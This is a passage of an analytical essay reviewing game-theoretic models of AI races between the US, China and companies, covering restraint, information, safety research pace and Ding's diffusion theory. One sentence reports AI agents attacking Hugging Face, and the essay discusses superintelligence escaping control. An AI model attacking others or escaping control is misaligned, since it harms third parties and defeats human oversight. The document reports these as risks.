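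But the result depends on c. If c is 3 instead of 1, the game becomes a stag hunt: mutual restraint still pays 6, while accelerating alone pays 5, mutual acceleration pays 3 and holding back alone pays 1. Changing the prize can have a similar effect. With c back at 1, raising the second country's payoff from 2 to 7 lowers the gain from accelerating to 0.75, which is less than c, so restraint becomes an equilibrium. A credible promise to share the benefits could raise the payoff in this way, much as lower enmity makes teams safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

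Holding back against a rival that accelerates is never worthwhile, however large c is, because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the shared cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, which seems likely. If one accelerating country imposed a cost of 3 and two together imposed a cost of 6, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 1 by holding back and 0 by accelerating too. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

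In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability p it doesn't arrive in a given round, and they collect interim returns instead: C each if both held back, D each if both accelerated, and F for a country that accelerated alone. If each country must choose one policy and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

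In the example where c is 1, the second bracket also equals 1, so C must be larger than F. This means careful development must have a higher payoff than accelerating alone in the years before AGI. The difference has to be 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 1 if p is 0.5. Such an advantage for careful development is hard to believe in an industry where the faster developer usually wins the customers.

Retaliation makes restraint easier. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates, and from then on accelerates for good. Let C be 2, D be 1 and F be 3, and let a country that holds back alone get no interim return. Restraint fails under fixed policies, because C is smaller than F. The threat of retaliation sustains restraint if p is above 0.5, meaning that AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in any given round. If AGI seems more likely than that, a country can hope to win before retaliation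 does it much harm.

Abraham and colleagues keep p constant. If both countries expected p to fall below the threshold in a known round, restraint would break down earlier too, because in the round before there would be no future cooperation left to protect. Under this model, then, there is some hope for restraint while AGI is distant or its date is uncertain, but much less once AGI is close.

### Followers that gamble

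Unlike both of these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a racer wait until it understands the technology better. Two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e always below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

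A simplified calculation shows when a state that is behind will risk deploying its AI. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is larger the more the state wants to avoid defeat. If the state waits, it is sure to lose, so waiting is worth −e. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Deploying is therefore worth −0.2 − 0.5e, which is better than waiting when e exceeds 0.4. If weaker technology cut its chance of winning to 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only when e exceeded 0.8. A weak follower therefore usually waits, while a fairly capable one takes the risk if it badly wants to avoid defeat.

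The full model supports this, and it also shows how the risk of disaster changes as the follower catches up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, catching up can lower the risk, because the follower can then wait, or deploy something it understands better, and still hope to win. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, catching up raises the risk, because the follower starts to compete seriously.

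In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller gap between two teams that know each other's capability always means less safety, and when the gap is zero the winner takes no precautions at all. The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues let a team win only by outscoring its rival in a single contest, whereas a state that catches up in the model of Stafford and colleagues gains time as well as a better chance of winning. The second model is more realistic because AI developers learn about their systems over months and years, but the extra time matters only if the states would use it to learn. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may do more good than trying to adjust the gap, and they don't conclude that outsiders should help the follower.

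They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity set at 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version if each deployment has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, even when the states are level. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it if they are level, but a follower still holds back. Below about 17%, both always use it. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but the whole race more dangerous. Once the risk is below about 17%, reducing it further would make the race safer.

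Bitter rivals, with an enmity of 0.6, accept more risk before they hold back. They are therefore more likely to be using the most powerful version already, in which case making it safer is simply a benefit. Stafford and colleagues chose the parameters that produce these percentages, and they look at the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several, but the mechanism is plausible. They point out that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that governments might start using them because of partial improvements, while serious dangers remained. Similarly, a government could decide to connect a powerful AI model to weapons or power grids because a new method had made the model somewhat more reliable. Whether the method helped would depend on what the government would have done without it.

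### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that knowing how capable the teams are can increase the risk. In their table, the risk for two bitter rivals rises from 0% when neither knows how capable either team is to 42% when both know. A leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know how it compares can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway.

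The risk is lowest in the column where teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. It poorly describes today's developers, which test their models against their rivals' and publish the scores. For teams that know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' slightly raises the risk in most rows of the table. But when skill matters less (μ = 1) and enmity is 0.5, it lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%.

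Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more general reason for doubt. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in k gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

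In general, more decisive races are more dangerous, because giving up safety buys a larger chance of victory. As m approaches 0, no state cuts safety. Decisiveness also determines whether public information helps. Public information discourages a state that learns it is far behind, but it leads states that learn they are closely matched to cut safety sharply. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Even then the added danger may be small. At these values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

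Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have avoided a dangerous race if it had shown its real forces. Their opposite case is Sputnik, which was launched publicly in October 1957. The gap was small, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite within four months.

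They also suggest that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

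These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race is mainly evidence that a state that thinks it is behind will build more, not that it will take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test, so fear of a rival can't on its own explain the decision to go ahead with it.

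In a race that lasts for years, information also lets each side respond if the other speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any moment. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because the longer its rival takes to react, the larger the lead it can build and the more tempting it is to cheat. This favours openness for a reason that the models of a single choice leave out. A state that learns its rival is close behind may take more risks, but a state that can't see what its rival is doing can't make its own restraint depend on the rival's. Not being able to see the rival seems the larger problem in the present race, where new models are frequent and there is time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues' warning will matter more if the last stage turns out to be short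 and decisive.

### Testing the assumptions

#### A single winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whoever finishes first gets the whole prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country also benefits, but less than the first. If copying the leader were easy enough for the second country's benefit (B) to exceed the first's (A), neither country would gain by accelerating to be first.

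Fudenberg and Koh model a race without a single winner. Both firms earn profits until a disaster ends the game, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival becomes more capable. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 5% a year if they race and by 3% if they keep pace with safety research. Both would then prefer keeping pace if racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster above about 2%.

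The two firms may race even if both would prefer not to. When the danger is low, they can sustain only racing. When it is moderate, they can sustain either racing or restraint, and when it is high, they can sustain only restraint. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore arise without a single winner, but only if the danger is too small to make either firm stop on its own and large enough that both regret racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

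#### States as single actors

Abraham and colleagues assume that each government sets the pace for its companies, but several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. If each counts as a team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race has five or more teams instead of two. With μ = 2, enmity of 0.5 and all capabilities known, this raises the risk from 23% to 45%.

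*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this competition between companies. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that limits how much compute each spends on research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than the common rule.

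Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario and adjusts the strength of competition until the companies choose to put half their compute into research. The example therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if companies race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they do. It also suggests that such a rule must cover speed. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

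A government that can bind all its companies would turn a race among many companies into a race between two countries. That would lower the risk in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the two countries would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

#### Safety as a pure cost in speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that goes from no precautions to complete safety loses a full point from its score. If it lost only t points, the follower would have to give up d/t of safety to close a gap of d, and the leader's safety would rise to d/(te), where e is enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 when a completely safe team loses a full point. If that team loses only 0.1, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

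Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety measures would cause little delay or, in these terms, that t is small. If that is right, the dilemma remains only for measures that would cause months or years of delay, and for rivals that are almost level.

Haste might also slow a country down, because accelerated development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, as Abraham and colleagues mention. If careful development made a country more likely to be first, so that x were above one half, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. They consider this unrealistic for AGI, and the industry's record so far gives little reason to disagree. Developers have paused after accidents, but none has shown that being careful got it to the frontier sooner.

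#### Disaster compared with defeat

The models are most alarming when losing is about as bad as a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the two are equally bad only at e = 1. At lower values a disaster is worse, and teams take more care. But with a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety only if e is 0.2 or less, meaning that defeat is at most a fifth as bad for the follower as a disaster.

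*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the bolder argument that even the prospect of a terrible disaster would not restrain a state. If a rival's failure would ruin both countries, waiting is no safer than racing, so the shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision. This is correct for a risk that the rival will create regardless. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the cost c cancels in the same way when the other country has already accelerated. But it doesn't cancel when the other country is holding back, because the first to accelerate creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. It also doesn't cancel when a second reckless project adds to the danger.

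How bad defeat would be depends partly on what each country believes, and political leaders can change what their rivals believe. Aschenbrenner's predictions imply that e is close to 1 for Americans, meaning that losing would be almost as bad as a disaster, and the same is true for any Chinese official who believes them. If both countries instead come to see a disaster as much worse than losing, the prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt.

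## The case that restraint serves each state's own interest

In a stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Some writers think superintelligence puts the United States and China in this position. They argue that even a government that cares only about its own survival and power would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, because a disaster caused by its own AI would destroy it along with everyone else.

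### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises that many supporters of racing accept. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to create serious risks of war, loss of control and the end of democracy in the winning country.

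An American AI project could lead to war if China believed it would soon cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, because China would then have a reason to attack before the project was finished. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could escape this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the United States gains little by racing if China can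 steal its work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

It is unclear how likely such an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which players who were behind regularly went to war, but players in a game don't risk their own cities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful, because an attack might not destroy the rival's programme and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The danger of war therefore depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously, as Katzke and Futerman assume they do.

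Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control. This follows directly from the premise. They also think escape would be more likely. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, because other countries could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. Such a jump would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and the methods that had worked on weaker systems might fail. This is plausible, but it shows only that the risk is higher if the premise is true, and they take no position on how high it is.

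The argument about democracy is aimed at people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy. A small group that controlled a superintelligence could dominate its own country as easily as foreign ones, and a race would make this more likely because the project would be hurried and secret. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's position, but it is a weaker reason for both states to show restraint. Chinese leaders have no reason to hold back to protect American democracy, although they might fear whoever ran their own project. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence might welcome the power.

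None of this applies to people who reject the first premise. A government can sell chips and set standards without trying to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to a general American lead in technology.

### Dangers that alignment doesn't remove

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AGI. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Many supporters of racing treat safety as a technical problem. These supporters think that once researchers solve alignment, which means making AI act as its users or designers intend, the winner can use AI safely.

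Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that aligned AI could still lead to catastrophe, which they define as something about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power. A country that was losing could start a war. Rapid changes could disrupt one institution after another until society could not recover. Competition could also lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they lost control, even though each system did what its owner wanted. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and new institutions, and better AI can speed up that work only so much.

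They also think racing undermines the technical work. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when a model fails. And if racing doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This is a good answer to the claim that faster progress helps safety research by giving researchers better models to study sooner.

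Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

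These numbers support restraint only very weakly. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. But their arguments support restraint more strongly than their numbers do. They lower the payoff for mutual racing because of the dangers but not the payoff for racing alone, although a state that raced alone would face most of the same dangers. If the payoff for racing alone also fell by a point, to 2, the game would be a true stag hunt.

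Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues still see no sign in 2026 that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race to superintelligence could prompt the Chinese effort that Americans fear.

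### How likely a disaster has to be

A short calculation shows when the game is a stag hunt. Suppose that if neither state races, nothing changes, and call this outcome 0. A state that races alone is sure to be first. With probability p its AI causes a disaster that costs it D, and otherwise it wins something worth W. Racing alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, so holding back is the best reply to restraint when

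p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% for restraint to serve a state's own interest. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the chance has to exceed only 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, only 1%.

If the rival races, by contrast, holding back doesn't help. If two racing states are equally likely to win and only the first AI matters, then the second state to race adds nothing to the danger, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. Below the threshold, each state therefore races whatever its rival does, and above it, each prefers to match its rival.

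The value of losing to the rival doesn't appear in the threshold, because a state that considers racing alone has no rival to lose to. Fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does affect how much the United States would have to trust China. If a rival's victory would cost a state L, and the state is unsure whether the rival will hold back, it should hold back itself only if its confidence in the rival is high enough. With D at nine times W, the required confidence is:

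| Chance of disaster | Losing is as bad as winning is good (L = W) | Losing is as bad as a disaster (L = D) |
|---|---|---|
| **11%** | 90% | 98% |
| **20%** | 44% | 80% |
| **50%** | 11% | 38% |

Just above the threshold, then, restraint is possible in theory but requires near certainty about the rival. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing, inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In the payoffs they seem to intend, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state would then need to be only about 11% sure of its rival. (The table they print gives the 2 to the state that holds back and the 0 to the racer, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.)

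But they also assume that states consider being at a rival's mercy to be as bad as human extinction. This is the right-hand column, where a state that sees a 20% chance of disaster still needs to be 80% sure that its rival will also hold back.

The decision to build superintelligence depends heavily on beliefs about the rival, as one of their own examples shows. In it, the United States thinks that building carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that not building carries a 20% risk that China will build instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

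### Four outcomes of a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either race or pause. Unlike in the calculation above, somebody builds superintelligence even if both states hold back. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, and otherwise the result is safe. Pausing removes this risk if the pausing state wins, but lowers that state's capability by 0.15 points. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

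If both states make the same choice, a leader that is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ)).

Since one state always wins, σ measures luck, though the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. σ is the inverse of m, the decisiveness of the race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Let the states be level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its payoff is

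0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This falls below 0.5 when C is more than about 1.6. From that point on, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

Pausing against a racer is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the racer will probably win anyway. Pausing is therefore better only when C exceeds about 8.9.

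The result changes if one state is ahead. The names in this table are the paper's, and the ranges follow from its formulas:

| Outcome | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption:** both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| **Trust:** both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
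| **Safe Harmony:** both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A leader that is 0.2 ahead has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, so it has little to gain by taking risks. The follower has only a 12% chance if both pause but 38% if it races alone. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause expect China to do. Above 3.6, the follower pauses too. It no longer has to trust the leader, because the leader would pause whatever the follower did. In this model, a clear lead makes mutual restraint harder to reach than between equals, but less fragile once both states fear a catastrophe enough.

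A smaller prize also favors restraint. If the states are level and W is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable when C reaches about 0.8, and pausing is the better response to a racing rival once C exceeds 5.9. More luck also lowers these thresholds, because a racer can be less sure that taking risks will bring victory. With W back at 1 and σ doubled to 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The paper presents its results as an argument for a moratorium, but it models something closer to slow and careful development. After a mutual pause, one state still builds superintelligence and gets the winner's advantage. If instead neither state built anything and the status quo was worth 0.5 to each, a state that broke the moratorium would be certain to win, and C would have to exceed 2.3, not 1.6, to deter it. States would therefore have to fear catastrophe more to keep a real moratorium than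 to keep the paper's pause, unless they valued the status quo more highly.

The paper assumes a 15% risk and supports it with surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, though many give higher odds to a wider range of disasters. If racing carried a 5% risk, a mutual pause between level states would become stable at a C of about 2.9. Even this may understate the change, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed, so lowering the risk makes racing less tempting as well as less dangerous.

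### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other's choices, unlike a state that chooses once between racing and pausing. Safety research steadily raises a safety threshold, the level of capability that developers can handle without risk. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk doesn't fall as the leader moves further above the threshold, and may rise. If the leader stops, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

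In an earlier example, both firms' profits grew by 5% a year if they raced and by 3% if they kept pace with safety research. Suppose that a year of racing adds 10% to a firm's own profits and takes 5% off its rival's, and that safety research advances at 60% of full speed. A firm that slows to that pace while its rival races loses 4 percentage points of growth a year. If its rival slows too, the firm regains 2 points, so each firm loses only 2 points when both slow down.

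These costs determine how high the risk must be before the firms can sustain restraint. If being above the threshold carries an annual risk of disaster below 2%, they can sustain only racing. Between 2% and 4%, they can sustain either racing or restraint, and a firm that slows down alone gets a brief period of safety but loses its lead. Above 4%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

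In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader has to give up its lead for restraint to work. The firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it. Both firms keep pace with safety research only once they are level. The opportunity for restraint can also pass, because if capabilities are already too far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing. Waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would not remove the danger soon enough. The need to let the rival catch up makes the model awkward for Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down but wants the United States to keep its lead.

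Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 60%, the two thresholds would fall from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%, because a state would have to slow down less to keep pace with it. A somewhat safer system can still tempt states to deploy it, as Stafford and colleagues found, but states have less reason to get ahead of safety research when it keeps up with AI.

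Hidden capabilities can prevent restraint when the danger is moderate. Suppose firms discount future profits by 8% a year and see a rival's new models only after a delay. If the annual risk is 3%, the firms can sustain restraint with delays of up to about 13 years. At 2.2%, the limit falls to about two years. Above 4% they can sustain restraint whatever the delay, and below 2% they would race even without a delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

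Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results might apply to states, and there are reasons to expect states to behave differently. The firms in their model care only about profit, while a state would also care about the people a disaster would kill, which gives it more reason for restraint. But no firm in the model can win outright, and a government that expected the leader to gain a decisive military advantage would be much less willing to let its rival catch up.

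The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would achieve the highest growth by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

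### Leaders who doubt the danger

All of these thresholds depend on what leaders believe, and leaders may misjudge the risk. A president who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but only 2% likely, will want to race even if China holds back. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. W could also be very large for some leaders, especially old ones who expect AI to cure ageing.

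*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that concern is rising, citing polls, open letters from researchers, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. But most of these government actions date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. His remark in September 2026 that winning would help address the risks is better evidence of what the American government now believes.

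Accidents might change leaders' minds, but they have not yet done so in Washington. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face as a sign that AI systems already break rules knowingly. Trump made his remark less than three weeks after OpenAI published its report on the attack.

The two governments may also disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose that both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, but the United States puts the probability of disaster at 20% and China puts it at 5%. China's estimate is below the threshold, so it would race even if the United States held back. The United States would expect this and race too. Mutual restraint without enforcement therefore depends on the less worried government. The models are little help in this case because they generally assume that both sides see the same danger.

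Such a disagreement needn't rule out a deal. If losing is as bad as winning is good, China in this example still prefers mutual restraint, worth 0, to mutual racing, worth −0.45W. It would like to race alone, but it might hold back if it knew that the United States would notice quickly and respond. The prospect of a quick response is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, and it requires better monitoring than a stag hunt does.

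A state's interest also differs from its leaders' interests. A president who faces an election within four years may care more about visible progress than about a disaster that might happen under a successor. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves this out of its model but acknowledges that short-term politics may conflict with a country's long-term interest.

### Getting out of a race

A stag hunt can end in a race even if both governments see the danger clearly, because a state can know that its rival is rational without knowing which of the two equilibria the rival expects. Katzke and Futerman overlook this when they suggest that two states that knew each other to be rational would have little reason to cheat. American and Chinese companies are already competing to build better models, and Trump has promised to stay ahead, so each government has some reason to expect the other to keep racing.

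Threats could make restraint harder. A state that prepares to attack its rival's data centres may want only to prevent a race, but the rival may conclude that it has to finish first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience matters because, as Jervis argued, states cooperate more easily when they could withstand being cheated. In the earlier table, reducing the harm from losing from D to W lowers the required confidence from 80% to 44% when the chance of disaster is 20%. Governments could benefit similarly by starting with limits that would do them little harm if the other side broke them, such as a short pause in training the largest models, and extending them only if both sides complied.

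## The case that there is no single race to win

Most formal models of AI rivalry have a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. Some scholars doubt that advanced AI will have either. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and new goods would need factories. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest.

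### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, co-author of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, gave this view its fullest historical defence in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book asks how technological revolutions lead one great power to overtake another economically. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more than dominance of new, fast-growing industries such as textiles or chemicals. He calls the usual explanation, which emphasises those industries, leading-sector theory. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and work well with other inventions. In his account, the country that adopts them most widely gains most, whoever invented them.

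Spreading a technology across many sectors can add more to a country's economy than dominating one industry. Suppose an industry makes up 5% of the economy and doubles its output by taking over the world market. The economy grows by 5%. If a general-purpose technology instead raises output by 10% across sectors that make up 80% of the economy, the economy grows by 8%.

Wide adoption requires many people who can adapt the technology to particular factories and offices. Ding calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". Examples include the night lectures at British mechanics' institutes during the First Industrial Revolution and the computer science degrees that universities were awarding by the late twentieth century. Adoption also takes a long time. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity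 statistics. The productivity gains appeared only in the 1990s.

In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI. This follows the same infrastructure logic as Ding and Dafoe, and suggests that the US government should worry less about who has the best model and more about whether ordinary businesses use AI well.

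### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is the most useful of Ding's cases because the two theories predict different outcomes. In the 1980s, when American officials were drawing up their lists of critical technologies, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and led innovation in several other key industries. If leading sectors decided which country rose, Japan should have overtaken the United States.

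Japan did not overtake the United States economically. Ding argues this was because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Japan made excellent electronics, but computers did not change its service industries enough to raise productivity across the economy. The United States had a broader base of software engineers, trained in its new computer science departments, who could put computers to work in firms that did not make them. American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

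In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen explain that Japan's case matters because Japan dominated new industries without spreading the technology widely. A country that dominates a new industry early may also be more likely to spread the technology widely, so it is hard to tell which of the two made it rich.

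David Kang objects in the same roundtable that Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was so much smaller. He also blames its later stagnation on its unwillingness to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, and at 3% it would have ended up nearly twice as large. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These two figures can't have been measured the same way. Ding also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of the output per person would make its economy only about 43% as large.

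Kang's point about population therefore explains a good deal of why Japan didn't overtake the United States in total output. It doesn't explain why American productivity pulled ahead in the 1990s, and Ding's theory does better there. But slow adoption of computers and resistance to reform may have had the same causes, and a single case isn't enough to separate them.

Ding's other cases fit the theory too. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because its engineers spread mechanisation across many industries. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding also uses statistics on a larger group of countries to examine the link between software engineering training and the spread of computers. That evidence is much more relevant to whether skills lead to adoption than to whether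 adoption leads to power.

### What would count against the theory

A clear counterexample would be a great power that overtook its rival by dominating one new industry while using the general-purpose technology of the day less widely. Another would be a country that adopted the technology most widely and still fell behind. But with only three industrial revolutions to study, there are few chances to find either.

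The theory also risks being circular. Daniel Drezner complains that nobody can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose, and Wei and Solingen make a similar complaint about which kinds of training count as effective. If historians choose both after seeing who won, the theory will fit any outcome. Ding answers that researchers can measure a technology's breadth early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use its vocabulary.

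AI offers a better test, because Ding has made his forecast before knowing the result. He thinks the United States is better placed than China because of its software engineers and its businesses' readiness to adopt new technology. It would count against his theory if China's productivity pulled ahead despite weaker skills, or if the country with the best models pulled ahead despite slow adoption. Kang already sees a warning sign in Ding's own figure that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from greater efficiency rather than more workers or capital. Ding replies that China's total output is still only about 65% of America's, and that the gap in efficiency is wider.

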